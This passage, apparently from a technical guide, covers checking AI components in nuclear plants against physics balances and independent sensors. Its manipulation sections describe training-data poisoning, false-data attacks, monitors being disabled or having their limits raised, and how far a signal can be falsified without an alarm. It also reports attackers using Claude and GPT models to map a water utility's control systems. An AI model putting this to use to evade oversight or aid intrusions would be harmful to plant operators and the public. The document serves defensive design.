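If all the transmitters in a group drifted together, comparing them with their average would not reveal the drift. NRC staff raised this concern, although they found no such case in the data. Their answer is a "backstop", a maximum period within which the plant must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. Sizewell B calibrates one transmitter from each group at every outage, and the whole group if monitoring flags any transmitter in it. A single transmitter could still go up to eight years between calibrations.

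Other faults can affect a whole group of sensors. Some redundant transmitters share a sensing line, the narrow pipe that connects them to the process, so one valve left partly closed can disturb all their readings.

Drift monitoring can identify 31 of the 35 transmitter failure modes in the NRC draft. The other four include blocked holes that slow a transmitter's response. Engineers can look for blockages by comparing how quickly transmitters follow small natural fluctuations in the same pressure.

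US plants adopted the method slowly. The NRC approved on-line monitoring in 2000 with 14 conditions, and the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive, according to the US Department of Energy. The NRC completed a new safety evaluation in August 2021. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which developed the method, has since reported approvals for six reactor units.

### Working out a mass balance

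Many pipes have only one flow meter, so staff cannot compare it with a duplicate. They can instead check it using conservation of mass, because in steady running the water that enters a section of pipework must also leave it.

Suppose an inflow meter reads 100 kilograms a second and the meters on the two outflows read 60 and 37. The residual is

100 − 60 − 37 = 3

Each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squares of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the residual is

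√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

The residual is therefore 3 ÷ 0.87, or about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a residual this large about once in 1,900 readings, or roughly once every 31 hours at one reading a minute. Staff should therefore first check that the residual persists. If it still averages 3 after ten minutes, random error is no longer plausible.

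A leak of 3, an inflow meter that reads 3 too high and an outflow meter that reads 3 too low all give the same residual, so the balance alone does not identify the cause. Two more readings can separate them, one from a portable meter clamped to the inflow pipe and one of the flow into the sump where leaked water collects.

| Cause | Portable meter on the inflow pipe | Extra flow into the sump |
|---|---|---|
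| The inflow meter reads 3 too high | 97 | 0 |
| An outflow meter reads 3 too low | 100 | 0 |
| A leak of 3 | 100 | 3 |

Staff can use the sump reading to tell a leak from a bad meter, and then use the portable meter to help find which meter is bad. If they used only the portable meter and it read 100, they could rule out a fault in the inflow meter but couldn't tell a leak from a bad outflow meter. An empty sump is good evidence against a leak only if leaked water would drain there. Water escaping through a heat exchanger tube, for example, might end up in another cooling system.

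Smaller leaks are harder to find. A leak of 1 kilogram a second is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero in a single set of readings. The cumulative-sum test could detect it over time, but would respond the same way to a constant meter calibration error of 1 kilogram a second.

A balance can also fail because its assumptions are wrong. If a tank between the meters is filling at 3 kilograms a second, the residual is 3 kilograms a second even with no leak and no faulty meter. If the meters measure volume instead of mass, a temperature change also produces a residual. Water expands by about 1.5% between 20 and 60°C, so 100 litres heated over that range would leave as 101.5 litres.

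### Energy balances and physics models

An energy balance does the same for heat. Cooling water that flows at half a kilogram per second and warms by four degrees carries away about 8.4 kilowatts. Suppose the reading from the invented pump's bearing thermometer rises by five degrees, but the cooling water carries away no more heat than before. The thermometer may be faulty, or deposits in the cooler may be forcing the bearing to run hotter to shed the same amount of heat.

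A physics model predicts how several measurements change together. In a simple circuit, a centrifugal pump at 90% speed should deliver about 90% of its full flow and 81% of its full pressure rise, and use 73% of its full power. If the flow meter shows 80% but the pressure and power match the prediction, the meter is probably wrong. If all three differ from the prediction, the pump or the pipework may have changed.

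Such a model needs no examples of past failures, and its equations can apply in conditions the plant has never recorded. But engineers usually have to fit some of its parameters to the actual pump. Those parameters become outdated as the impeller wears, and a residual may then be caused by ordinary ageing instead of a new fault.

### Reconstructing each signal from the others

If engineers have no suitable equation, they can train a model to estimate each signal from the others. This is the reconstruction-based method described earlier, with a separate residual for each signal.

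The choice of signals limits what such a model can detect. The detector that missed a tube leak used only seven of the 46 quantities that Villarreal and colleagues recorded in their simulator. For a different pump with a similar leak, Godbole and colleagues used 53 signals, including the return flow and tank level of the cooling system that receives the leaking water. In one set of simulated data, the tank level was among the signals most strongly correlated with small leaks, even though the tank is not part of the pump.

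A learned reconstruction can also make healthy sensors look faulty. Suppose a model for the invented pump predicts that each of five related temperatures will change by the average change in the other four. The oil thermometer drifts eight degrees high. Its predicted value stays the same because the other four readings have not changed, so its residual is eight degrees. But the predicted values for the four healthy thermometers each rise by two degrees, so they appear to read two degrees low. With an alarm limit of 1.5 degrees, all five would set off an alarm.

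Some models also use a signal's own reading to reconstruct it, which can hide part of the fault. If the oil thermometer's own reading had half the weight, an eight-degree drift would raise its expected value by four degrees and leave a residual of only four. The drift would have to be twice as large to reach the same limit.

To find the bad sensor, engineers can leave out one signal at a time and repeat the reconstruction. If they leave out the faulty oil thermometer, the other four agree, but if they leave out a healthy thermometer, the disagreement remains. This takes much more work when two sensors fail together, because 20 signals form 190 pairs to test.

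Engineers can also train the model to recover the original values from deliberately corrupted readings, so that it learns to ignore a single bad input. However, a real fault may also start in a single signal, and the model could learn to ignore the fault's effect on other signals.

### Thirteen alerts on a feedwater pump

That difficulty arose at a real nuclear plant. In *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark studied a feedwater pump, which returns water to the reactor. Staff on a routine tour had noticed a problem when the pump was close to failure, and an inspection found uneven wear in a thrust bearing.

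The researchers had hourly readings from 35 channels over ten months, including vibration, shaft eccentricity (how far the shaft runs off-centre), seal-water flow and dissolved oxygen. They trained a neural network on periods well away from repairs and outages. It used the previous five hours of data to predict every signal for the next two hours. It raised an alert only if the total residual was large and came mostly from a few signals.

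There were 13 alert periods, and plant staff helped to identify the causes:

| Cause | Alert periods | Share of the anomaly score from the leading signal |
|---|---|---|
| Manual adjustment of the oxygen level | 4 | 59–84% |
| Shaft running further off-centre than normal | 5 | 53–79% |
| Failed vibration sensor or sensor power supply | 3 | 50–75% |
| The pump fault that led to the repair | 1 | 71% |

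The pump fault and the sensor failures looked very similar. Shaft eccentricity contributed 71% of the score for the pump fault, while a broken vibration sensor contributed 74% in another alert. Assuming that a problem in one signal meant a bad sensor would have led operators to dismiss the most important alert of the ten months. The broken sensor was easy to recognise because it reported zero vibration, which a simple signal-quality check could have caught before the network ran.

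One alert also looks like contamination. A vibration sensor that had lost its power supply accounted for only half the score, while two other signals together contributed 30%. The researchers did not test whether the failed sensor had caused the residuals in those two signals.

For the pump fault, the network raised a brief alert five days and ten hours before staff noticed the problem, and a lasting alert two days and 18 hours before. The network flagged 750 of 995 abnormal hours (75%) and eight of 5,831 normal hours (0.14%).

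When the researchers required an alert to last at least four hours, the detection rate rose to 85% because 114 hours that the network had missed now counted as normal. The network still caught 750 abnormal hours, the same number as before.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one pump with one major fault. The normal hours included data used to train the network, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher on new data. Saxena and colleagues also used trends in the sensor readings to decide when each fault began, so the confirmed outcomes partly depended on the signals being tested.

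### Reading the pattern

The pattern of residuals can suggest where to look first, but each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What can mimic it | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal departs and the others stay as expected | A sensor fault | An early or local equipment fault that only one sensor can detect | A second or portable instrument, then an inspection |
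| Several signals depart in ways that agree with physics | A real change in the process | A bad sensor in a control loop, which makes the controller change the process | An instrument outside the control loop |
| Several signals depart in ways that contradict physics | A shared fault, such as a lost power supply or wrong units after a software update | A balance with a false assumption, such as a constant tank level | Wiring and software records, and tank levels |
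| Signals are consistent but predictions are wrong | A model error or concept drift | Late data, an operator's change of speed after the forecast, or deliberate falsification of signals | A rerun with checked inputs and the speed the operator actually used |

A faulty sensor in a control loop can be particularly misleading because its own reading can look normal while readings from working sensors look abnormal. Suppose a flow meter reads 5% high and an automatic controller keeps the reading at its usual value of 100. The true flow falls to about 95, and the pressure and motor power fall with it. The pressure and power readings depart from their usual values and agree with each other, because the process really has changed.

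### Keeping the check separate

If the AI component and the check share sensors or training data, both can make the same error, and the residual between them can then be zero. Using a different type of model for the check would not help, because the error is in the data they share.

The check should therefore use at least one sensor that the AI component does not read, and an expected value from physics, a manufacturer's pump curve or a separate set of records. Reserving a sensor for the check may make the AI component somewhat less accurate, so installing an extra one may be worthwhile.

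In the invented plant, the high-temperature trip already has its own thermometer. An isolated one-way connection could send its readings to the monitor without letting the monitor affect the trip. If the pump model's thermometer read 77 degrees and the trip's read 72, staff would know that at least one was wrong, and could check both against a portable thermometer to find out which.

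## Detecting manipulation of data, sensors and the model

Manipulation is the deliberate alteration of sensors, data, the model or its outputs to change what the AI component does. A thermometer that reads five degrees low may be worn out, or someone may have altered its signal. The physical checks still apply, but agreement between sensors is weaker evidence of correct readings when manipulation is possible. Without manipulation, two thermometers rarely drift by the same amount in the same week, so if they agree, both are probably right. But an intruder who can reach both can change them together.

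Such attacks have already affected nuclear equipment. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Stuxnet, software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect AI systems to give attackers more openings than conventional software does, partly because someone can change a model's behaviour through its training data.

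### What someone could alter

The table follows the invented pump model's data from training to the operator and the pump's controller. It also includes the records and monitors that staff would use to investigate.

| Point | Possible alteration | Control that would reveal it | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sensor readings, or the recorded condition of a bearing | Access records, a hash of the approved data, comparison with the original inspection reports | Reports that were false from the start |
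| Model file | The numbers inside the model | A signature and hash check | A bad model that someone approved and signed |
| Live inputs | A value, its units or its time stamp | Comparison of two data paths, and physical consistency | A change at a sensor that both paths share |
| Outputs | A forecast or recommendation on its way to the screen | Comparison of the displayed value with the AI component's own record | A wrong output that the model itself produced |
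| Pump controller | The limits on speed | Comparison of the controller's program with an approved copy | A mistake in the approved copy |
| Logs | Past entries | Linked hashes, and a copy on a separate system | An entry that was false when the system wrote it |
| Monitor | An alarm limit, or whether the monitor runs at all | A regular test signal, and a check of its settings from another computer | A weakness that both computers share |

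The controller is on the list because the plant relies on it to tolerate bad speed recommendations. If an intruder widened its range from 90–100% to 40–100%, the earlier safety analysis would no longer apply, even if the pump model worked perfectly.

### Checking the training data and the model file

Suppose the invented plant trains its model on 3,000 inspection records, and someone has changed 60 of them from "worn" to "no wear". If an engineer compares 150 random records with the technicians' signed reports, the chance of finding at least one change is about 95%. If someone changed only five, the chance is 23%. Starting with the signed reports that record wear is more effective, because a plant has few of them and an engineer can check that every one appears correctly in the training data.

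Once the engineers have approved the data and trained the model, they can protect both with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Whenever the AI computer loads the model, it recalculates the model's fingerprint and compares it with the approved one.

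This check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the approved fingerprint. A digital signature makes that harder. The person who approves the model signs its fingerprint with a secret key, which stays off the plant network. The AI computer has only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one.

The signature should also cover the files that prepare the model's inputs. If someone changed the scaling of the temperature signal, an untouched model would receive wrong numbers. Checking stored files also does not test the copy running in the computer's memory. To test that copy, engineers can store 200 old inputs with the approved version's outputs, then run the inputs through the component every night. A fixed model should give the same outputs, apart from rounding. A larger difference means that the model, its software or its settings have changed.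 The test would miss a change that affects only other inputs.

None of these checks shows whether the approved model was any good. If false inspection reports went into the training data, the engineers would sign the resulting model in good faith, and every hash check would pass.

Suppliers can introduce changes too. CISA advises plants to require a list of the software components in each product, along with details of where its AI models come from and where the supplier hosts them.

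### Comparing duplicate data and protecting the logs

A reading often passes through several computers before it reaches an AI component. In the invented plant, the bearing thermometer could also feed a recorder through a separate cable. A program would compare the recorder's value with the one the pump model received in the same minute. A difference larger than rounding error would show that the reading had changed along one of the routes. If someone tampered with the thermometer itself, both routes would carry the same false value, so the plant also needs the separate sensors and balances described earlier.

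The same method works for outputs. Suppose the AI component records a forecast of 88 degrees, but the operator's display records that it showed 78. The problem then lies between the component and the display.

Logs need protection because investigators will rely on them after an incident. One method is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who changes an entry then breaks its link to the next one, and would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The plant can guard against this by sending the latest hash every few minutes to a system that the AI computer's administrators cannot alter.

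A monitor that has failed or been switched off raises no alarms, just like one that has found no problems. It should therefore send a signal every minute to a second computer, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. The second computer can also check the monitor's settings, because a monitor whose alarm limit has been raised from 3 degrees to 30 still sends the signal but gives little protection.

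### What network monitoring and physical checks each miss

Intrusion detection systems look for signs of an attacker on computers and networks. Network-based systems examine the messages between machines, while host-based systems examine the programs, files and logins on one machine. Both can search for known attack patterns or for departures from a baseline of normal activity. The baseline method works better on plant networks than on office networks because the same plant machines exchange much the same messages every minute.

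These systems can still miss a false value from an authorised device. Suppose the invented pump's bearing is at 85 degrees, but someone has altered its temperature transmitter's settings so that it sends 70. The message comes from the right device, at the right time and in the right format. Encryption would protect the false reading on its way to the AI component but wouldn't correct it. Dahm and colleagues note that an intruder's early exploration of a network often triggers alarms, but that false data sent later may not. They suggest a slight transmission delay, which the false data might cause, as a possible sign. A heat balance has a better chance of revealing the false temperature, because it doesn't depend on who sent the message.

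Physical checks have the opposite weakness. They cannot detect an intruder who has only read data. Reading data does not change any flow, pressure or temperature, so every residual stays normal.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies described such a case in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Attackers used AI to write scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies think the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The most targeted sectors included energy, chemicals and water.

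Plant staff can look for several signs that NSA lists:

- connections to a controller from a computer that engineers don't use for that purpose;
- commands that write to a controller outside planned maintenance periods;
- changes to a controller's settings without a work order;
- activity at unusual hours, or in a pattern that suggests a script instead of a person;
- new monitoring software that nobody authorised.

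NSA also recommends comparing each controller's firmware (its built-in software) with a trusted "gold copy" and checking its control logic for changes. In the invented plant, these checks could reveal an altered speed limit before the pump ran at a dangerous speed.

### Giving the AI component its own identity

The attackers' scripts imitated monitoring tools, so a plant that runs real monitoring tools has to be able to tell the two apart. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies asked for logs that record the AI system under its own identity, separate from people and ordinary machines.

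Suppose the invented pump model uses its own account, which reads 20 signals a minute from a data server. If that account tried to read a controller's program or log in to another computer, staff would know at once that something was wrong. If the model shared an account with the maintenance team, the same attempt might look like an engineer's normal work. A separate account also helps investigators determine, after an incident, whether a person or the AI system made a change.

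The guidance also recommends that plants record network connections to AI systems and track outgoing data by device and identity. An AI project often gathers data from across a plant in one place, and CISA warns that an attacker could use such a collection to plan a more targeted attack. Outgoing traffic from a small AI component is easy to check. If each minute's outputs take 200 bytes, the invented pump model sends about 0.3 megabytes a day, so a two-gigabyte transfer would stand out.

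The guidance also covers threat models, which are structured lists of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. CISA wants these lists to include data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model err). It suggests using ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems from the non-profit MITRE, alongside the catalogues security teams already use.

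CISA also wants plants to define a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. Last night's backup may already contain the manipulation, so it is safer to keep several signed backups from different dates.

The guidance describes what to log and control, but gives no figures for how many attacks these measures detect.

### The PUR-1 experiment

Better figures exist for one physical check. Dahm and colleagues tested whether a learned model could recognise false data that made a reactor appear to shut down while it was still running at high power. They used PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana with fully digital controls.

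The researchers collected 265,000 seconds of data between August 2022 and June 2023. Of these, 200,000 seconds formed the normal dataset, which covered 33 periods of operation, from start-up to shutdown. They used 60% of this dataset to train the models and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. The training data contained no attacks.

The researchers compared four types of neural network and chose a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. A recurrent network processes readings in time order and carries a summary of earlier readings forward. A GRU learns how much of that summary to keep at each step. This one used the last 30 seconds of eight signals to predict the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. The signals were the neutron count itself, its rate of change, and the positions and movements of three control rods, which operators move to raise or lower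 the power.

The researchers scaled the neutron counts to run from 0 to 1 in the training data. The method raises an alarm if the average residual exceeds 0.07 over the last five seconds or 0.04 over the last 60. If the residual suddenly rose from zero to 0.16, the short window would trigger an alarm after three seconds. If it rose to 0.05 and stayed there, only the long window would trigger one, after 49 seconds.

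To test the method, Dahm and colleagues inserted real shutdown data into recordings of steady running. They made three falsified datasets of 1,560 seconds each. The first had only a false neutron count, the second added a false rate of change, and the third added false positions for all three rods. They also tested the method on nine real power changes and 11 real scrams (rapid shutdowns) to see whether ordinary events would set off the alarm.

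| Data | Seconds classified correctly | Falsified seconds detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 99.2% | – |
| Real power changes | 99.9% | – |
| Real scrams | 99.2% | – |
| False neutron count | 93.5% | 80.7% |
| False count and rate of change | 93.4% | 80.5% |
| False count, rate of change and rod positions | 93.5% | 80.7% |

Accuracy was much lower without the two windows. When the researchers judged each second separately, with a limit of 0.1, they classified 72 to 73% of the seconds in the falsified datasets correctly.

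The 93% accuracy makes the method look better than it is, though. About two-thirds of the seconds in the falsified datasets were genuine, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored about 66%. The method missed nearly one in five falsified seconds. Most errors came just after the false data began, before the false power started to fall. Once the false power was falling, the method detected the attack every time, which is more useful for an operator to know than the percentage of seconds it classified correctly.

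False alarms affected less than 1% of seconds in each normal dataset. A rate of 0.8% is still about 29 seconds per hour of normal operation. These seconds may be clustered, so there could be far fewer than 29 separate alarms per hour.

### Finding the falsified signal

An alarm shows that the signals and the prediction disagree, but the operator also needs to know which signals to distrust. Dahm and colleagues used two methods to identify these signals.

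The first method adapts SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to a result. The program replaces the recent changes in one signal with a flat line, recalculates the prediction error, and repeats this for different combinations of signals. In the falsified data, the false signals agreed with each other because they came from the same recorded shutdown. Including their changes reduced the error, while including changes in the genuine signals had almost no effect.

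The second method uses three rules based on how the reactor works. A rod's recorded position should change when the rod moves. The reported rate of change should match a rate calculated from the neutron count. And the rate should not vary widely while all the rods are still. The table gives the share of flagged seconds that broke each rule.

| Falsified signals | Rod movement against position | Count against rate of change | Rate of change against rod movement |
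|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Count, rate of change and rod positions | 94% | 0% | 24.5% |

For real power changes and scrams, the figure was zero for every rule. Engineers can easily check the rules, and each broken rule points to a small group of signals. But the rules depend on knowledge of this reactor, and some of its signals vary too much for a simple rule.

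Dahm and colleagues treat two broken rules in a row as proof of false data, and rule out an equipment fault. Their tests don't support this, because none of them included a failed or drifting sensor. If the instrument that reports the rate of change got stuck, its readings would also be inconsistent with the neutron count. A broken rule is good evidence that something is wrong with the signals, but not that someone deliberately falsified them.

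### How far the PUR-1 result reaches

*An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), another study of PUR-1, notes that most nuclear research in this area uses simulated or synthetic data, which is often unrealistically clean. The PUR-1 results are more credible than most because they use real, noisy readings, but the attacks were artificial and all of one kind.

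There were also few false shutdowns. Each took at least 190 seconds, including the normal running before it, so a dataset of 1,560 seconds has room for only about eight. Detecting all eight would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%. The three datasets add little independent evidence because they used the same false event, with more signals altered each time.

A false shutdown is also a large and sudden change. Dahm and colleagues left slower changes, such as a drifting sensor, to future work. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and the signals for rod movement stayed genuine in every test. An attacker who knows how a monitor works may be able to stay below its detection limit.

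PUR-1 is very different from a power station. Its licence allows 10 kilowatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts, or 300,000 times as much. PUR-1 typically ran for about an hour and a half at a time, while a power reactor runs for months. The power of PUR-1 depends mainly on its control rods, but in a power reactor changes in coolant temperature and flow also have a strong effect. Engineers would have to retrain and retest the method at each plant, with new rules.

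Another approach is to check whether the readings are current by making small, unpredictable changes to the process and looking for their effects in the data, since old recordings would not contain them. In the invented plant, a controller could change the pump speed by half a percentage point at random times, which should alter the pressure rise by about 1%. Dahm and colleagues call this watermarking and note that it makes control less efficient. It would also add some of the wear that the plant's limits on speed changes are meant to prevent.

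### How quickly an intrusion can develop

A detector is useful only if it responds before the attacker does harm, and AI has shortened the time available. On 30 November 2026, CISA reported many incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. The targets included US government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA did not give the number of incidents but said the tools apply existing techniques faster and against more targets.

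The FBI had issued a warning about one of these tools, ARTEX, earlier that month. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that some intruders went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Energy and manufacturing companies were among the targets. MeriTalk also cites research by the security software vendor Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

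These figures are for ordinary computer networks, and an intruder in an office network still has to reach the plant's controls. One attempt to reach them failed at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the operational systems. In the campaign against Siemens controllers, the attackers used AI to help write their tools. None of these accounts describes an AI system taking over an industrial process by itself.

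Even so, plants should plan for intrusions that take hours instead of weeks. If staff at the invented plant review access records once a day, an intrusion at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, four times as long as the FBI's fastest cases took. An hourly hash check would reduce the average delay in detecting a changed model file to 30 minutes, and each check takes less than a second for a small model. Drift tests that need a day or more of data are too slow to be the main defence, though they may help investigators later.

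For now, these tools are likely to set off tripwires and decoys because they sacrifice stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). A decoy could be a fake controller on the plant network. Legitimate equipment has no reason to contact it, so any connection should trigger an immediate alarm. CISA recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and keeping logs on a separate, tamper-resistant system.

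Faster alarms don't help if nobody has authority to act on them. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to shut down a production system may take an hour. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack.

### Designing for the largest undetected deviation

Every detector has a limit, so engineers should ask how far a signal could be from the truth without raising an alarm, and whether the plant can tolerate that deviation. Dahm and colleagues count an attack as successfully detected if the alarm comes after the deviation exceeds the detection limit but before it becomes large enough to do harm. This is possible only if the detection limit is smaller than the deviation that would do harm. They treat deviations below the limit as harmless, but this depends on the plant, so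 engineers have to show that it is true for theirs.

Suppose the invented plant compares the pump model's thermometer with the separate one used by the high-temperature trip. The monitor raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 3 degrees on average over ten minutes. Ordinary calibration errors may already make them differ by 1 degree. If the model's thermometer is the one reading higher, someone could lower its reading by 4 degrees without setting off the alarm. Random errors mostly average out over ten minutes, so this is roughly the largest change that would go undetected.

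The operator slows the invented pump when the forecast reaches 85 degrees. Suppose the forecast is normally accurate to within 3 degrees and a false reading lowers it by another 4. The bearing could then reach 92 degrees before the operator acts. If damage begins at 95 degrees, the plant can tolerate this deviation with a margin of 3 degrees. With an alarm limit of 6 degrees instead of 3, the bearing could reach 95 degrees, leaving no margin.

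This assumes that a 4-degree error in the reading causes a 4-degree error in the forecast. A learned model may amplify the error, so engineers should check for this by altering old inputs and rerunning the model. They can't try every combination of 20 altered signals, so they should leave extra margin.

The time before an alarm matters as well as the size of the deviation. Suppose the false reading stays at 75 degrees while the bearing heats up by a degree a minute. Because the monitor uses a ten-minute average, and the calibration error adds to the delay, the alarm sounds only after nine minutes. By then the bearing is at 84 degrees, and the deviation has reached 9 degrees instead of 4. Staff have 11 minutes left before damage begins. If that isn't enough, the plant must rely on the separate trip, which the intruder must not be able to reach.

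A small deviation can also do harm slowly. A common rule of thumb is that lubricating oil deteriorates twice as fast for every 10 degrees of extra heat. The oil in a bearing that ran 4 degrees too hot all year would therefore deteriorate about a third faster. Changing the oil more often might be cheaper than a more sensitive monitor.

For inspection recommendations, the largest undetected deviation is measured in days without a recommendation rather than in degrees. With the error rates in the earlier example, the invented pump model would recommend an inspection on about 1.1% of days, mostly by mistake. If the days were independent, a single pump would have a 37% chance of going 90 days without a recommendation. An intruder who blocked every recommendation could go unnoticed for months. The plant can tolerate this only if its routine inspections and the high-temperature trip would be enough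 without the model.

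## Setting alarm limits and keeping false alarms manageable

An alarm that sounds when two thermometers differ by more than 3 degrees detects more tampering than one set at 6 degrees, but it also gives more false alarms. To choose between the two limits, engineers need to know how much harm a missed problem would do, how long staff need to act, and how many false alarms those staff can handle.

### Working back from the harm

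According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. Engineers can therefore set an alarm limit by working backwards from the point where damage would occur, allowing for the time operators need to respond.

In the invented plant, the bearing suffers damage from 95 degrees. Suppose a fault heats it by half a degree a minute. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, allows an operator ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. In that time the bearing warms by 5 degrees. If the monitor waits for three high readings in a row, it can lose another three minutes, or 1.5 degrees. The thermometer may also read 1 degree low. The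 highest acceptable limit is therefore

95 − 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 87.5 degrees

On the hottest days the healthy bearing reaches 85 degrees, so a limit of 86 or 87 would work. But if the fault heated the bearing by one degree a minute, the same calculation would give a limit of 81 degrees, and the alarm would sound on ordinary hot days. An alarm on the residual would help in cool weather, because it could sound long before the bearing reached 81. On the hottest days, a bearing that starts at 85 degrees reaches 95 in ten minutes, which is too fast for the operator to respond whatever the limit, so the plant has to rely on the automatic trip.

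For slower problems, the choice depends more on cost. Suppose lowering the threshold on the invented pump model's fault score from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch two more faults a year and add 60 needless inspections. At £2,000 each, the 62 extra inspections would cost £124,000, or £62,000 for each extra fault found. That is worthwhile if a missed fault typically costs £200,000, but not if it costs £30,000. This calculation leaves out any damage technicians do while inspecting healthy pumps.

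### Seventy-eight false alarms a day

A three-sigma limit (three standard deviations either side of the baseline average) looks strict, because a normally distributed reading falls outside it only 0.27% of the time. But the pump model's 20 signals, checked every minute, need 28,800 checks a day. If the readings are independent and normal, the expected number of false alarms is

28,800 × 0.0027 ≈ 78 a day

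To get one false alarm a month across all 20 signals, engineers would have to set the limits near 4.9 sigma. The signals are checked 864,000 times a month in total, so each check could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The wider limits would greatly delay the detection of small changes. A 2-sigma shift in one signal would take about 9 hours to detect on average, instead of 6 minutes.

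The 4.9-sigma figure also depends heavily on the readings being normally distributed, and real signals often have more extreme values. If the readings followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, the same limit would give about 42 false alarms a day. As with the drift tests, a trial on healthy records is a better guide.

### What a control room can absorb

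Whether 78 alarms a day is too many depends on what else the operator has to deal with. IChemE Safety Centre has collected the usual targets from the alarm standards of the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and from the guide of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users:

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
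| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in ten minutes) | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long period, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (EEMUA: fewer than 10) | More than 20 |
| Mix of low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

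These targets are for large process plants with central control rooms, and other sites may need different ones. ISA's site, ISA Interchange, gives about 12 alarms an hour as the manageable maximum and calls more than 30 very likely too demanding, but notes that not everyone agrees with these numbers. Operators may be able to handle even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and when the alarms are simple, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*.

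One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day for the whole console. False alarms from one hypothetical pump would use up more than half of that. Forty such pumps on one console would produce about 22 false alarms every ten minutes.

Operators in real control rooms have faced worse alarm loads. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where operators faced at least three or four hundred alarms a day, and investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. HSE reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion.

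### Cutting false alarms without losing small changes

Widening the limit is usually a poor way to reduce false alarms. The table compares it with two alternatives for the invented pump's 20 signals. It gives the average delay after a sudden shift in one signal, with the size of the shift measured in standard deviations. The calculations assume that readings are independent and normally distributed.

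| Rule | False alarms | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 | Delay, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 sigma | 78 a day | 44 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One reading beyond 4.9 sigma | About 1 a month | 14 days | 9 hours | 35 minutes |
| Three in a row beyond 2.4 sigma, on the same side | About 1 a month | 34 hours | 36 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Hourly average beyond 4 standard errors | About 1 a month | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |

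The persistence rule in the third row beats the 4.9-sigma limit for every shift in the table. However, it can never trigger an alarm before the third reading, and it misses a fault that comes and goes every other minute. It also helps much less when readings are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, a reading above three sigma has about a 45% chance of being followed by another, compared with 0.1% for independent readings. Engineers would then have to require a longer run or space the readings further apart.

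Sampling less often is simpler but wastes data. Taking one reading an hour, with three-sigma limits, would cut false alarms from 78 a day to 1.3 but make every detection delay 60 times as long. Hourly averages use all the readings, so they can reveal a small shift quickly, but a sudden, dangerous change may go undetected until the end of the hour. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, an hour of data contains only about as much information as four independent readings, and a shift of one standard deviation would take about two days to detect instead of an hour. The cumulative-sum test can also find small shifts, but it too works less well when readings are correlated.

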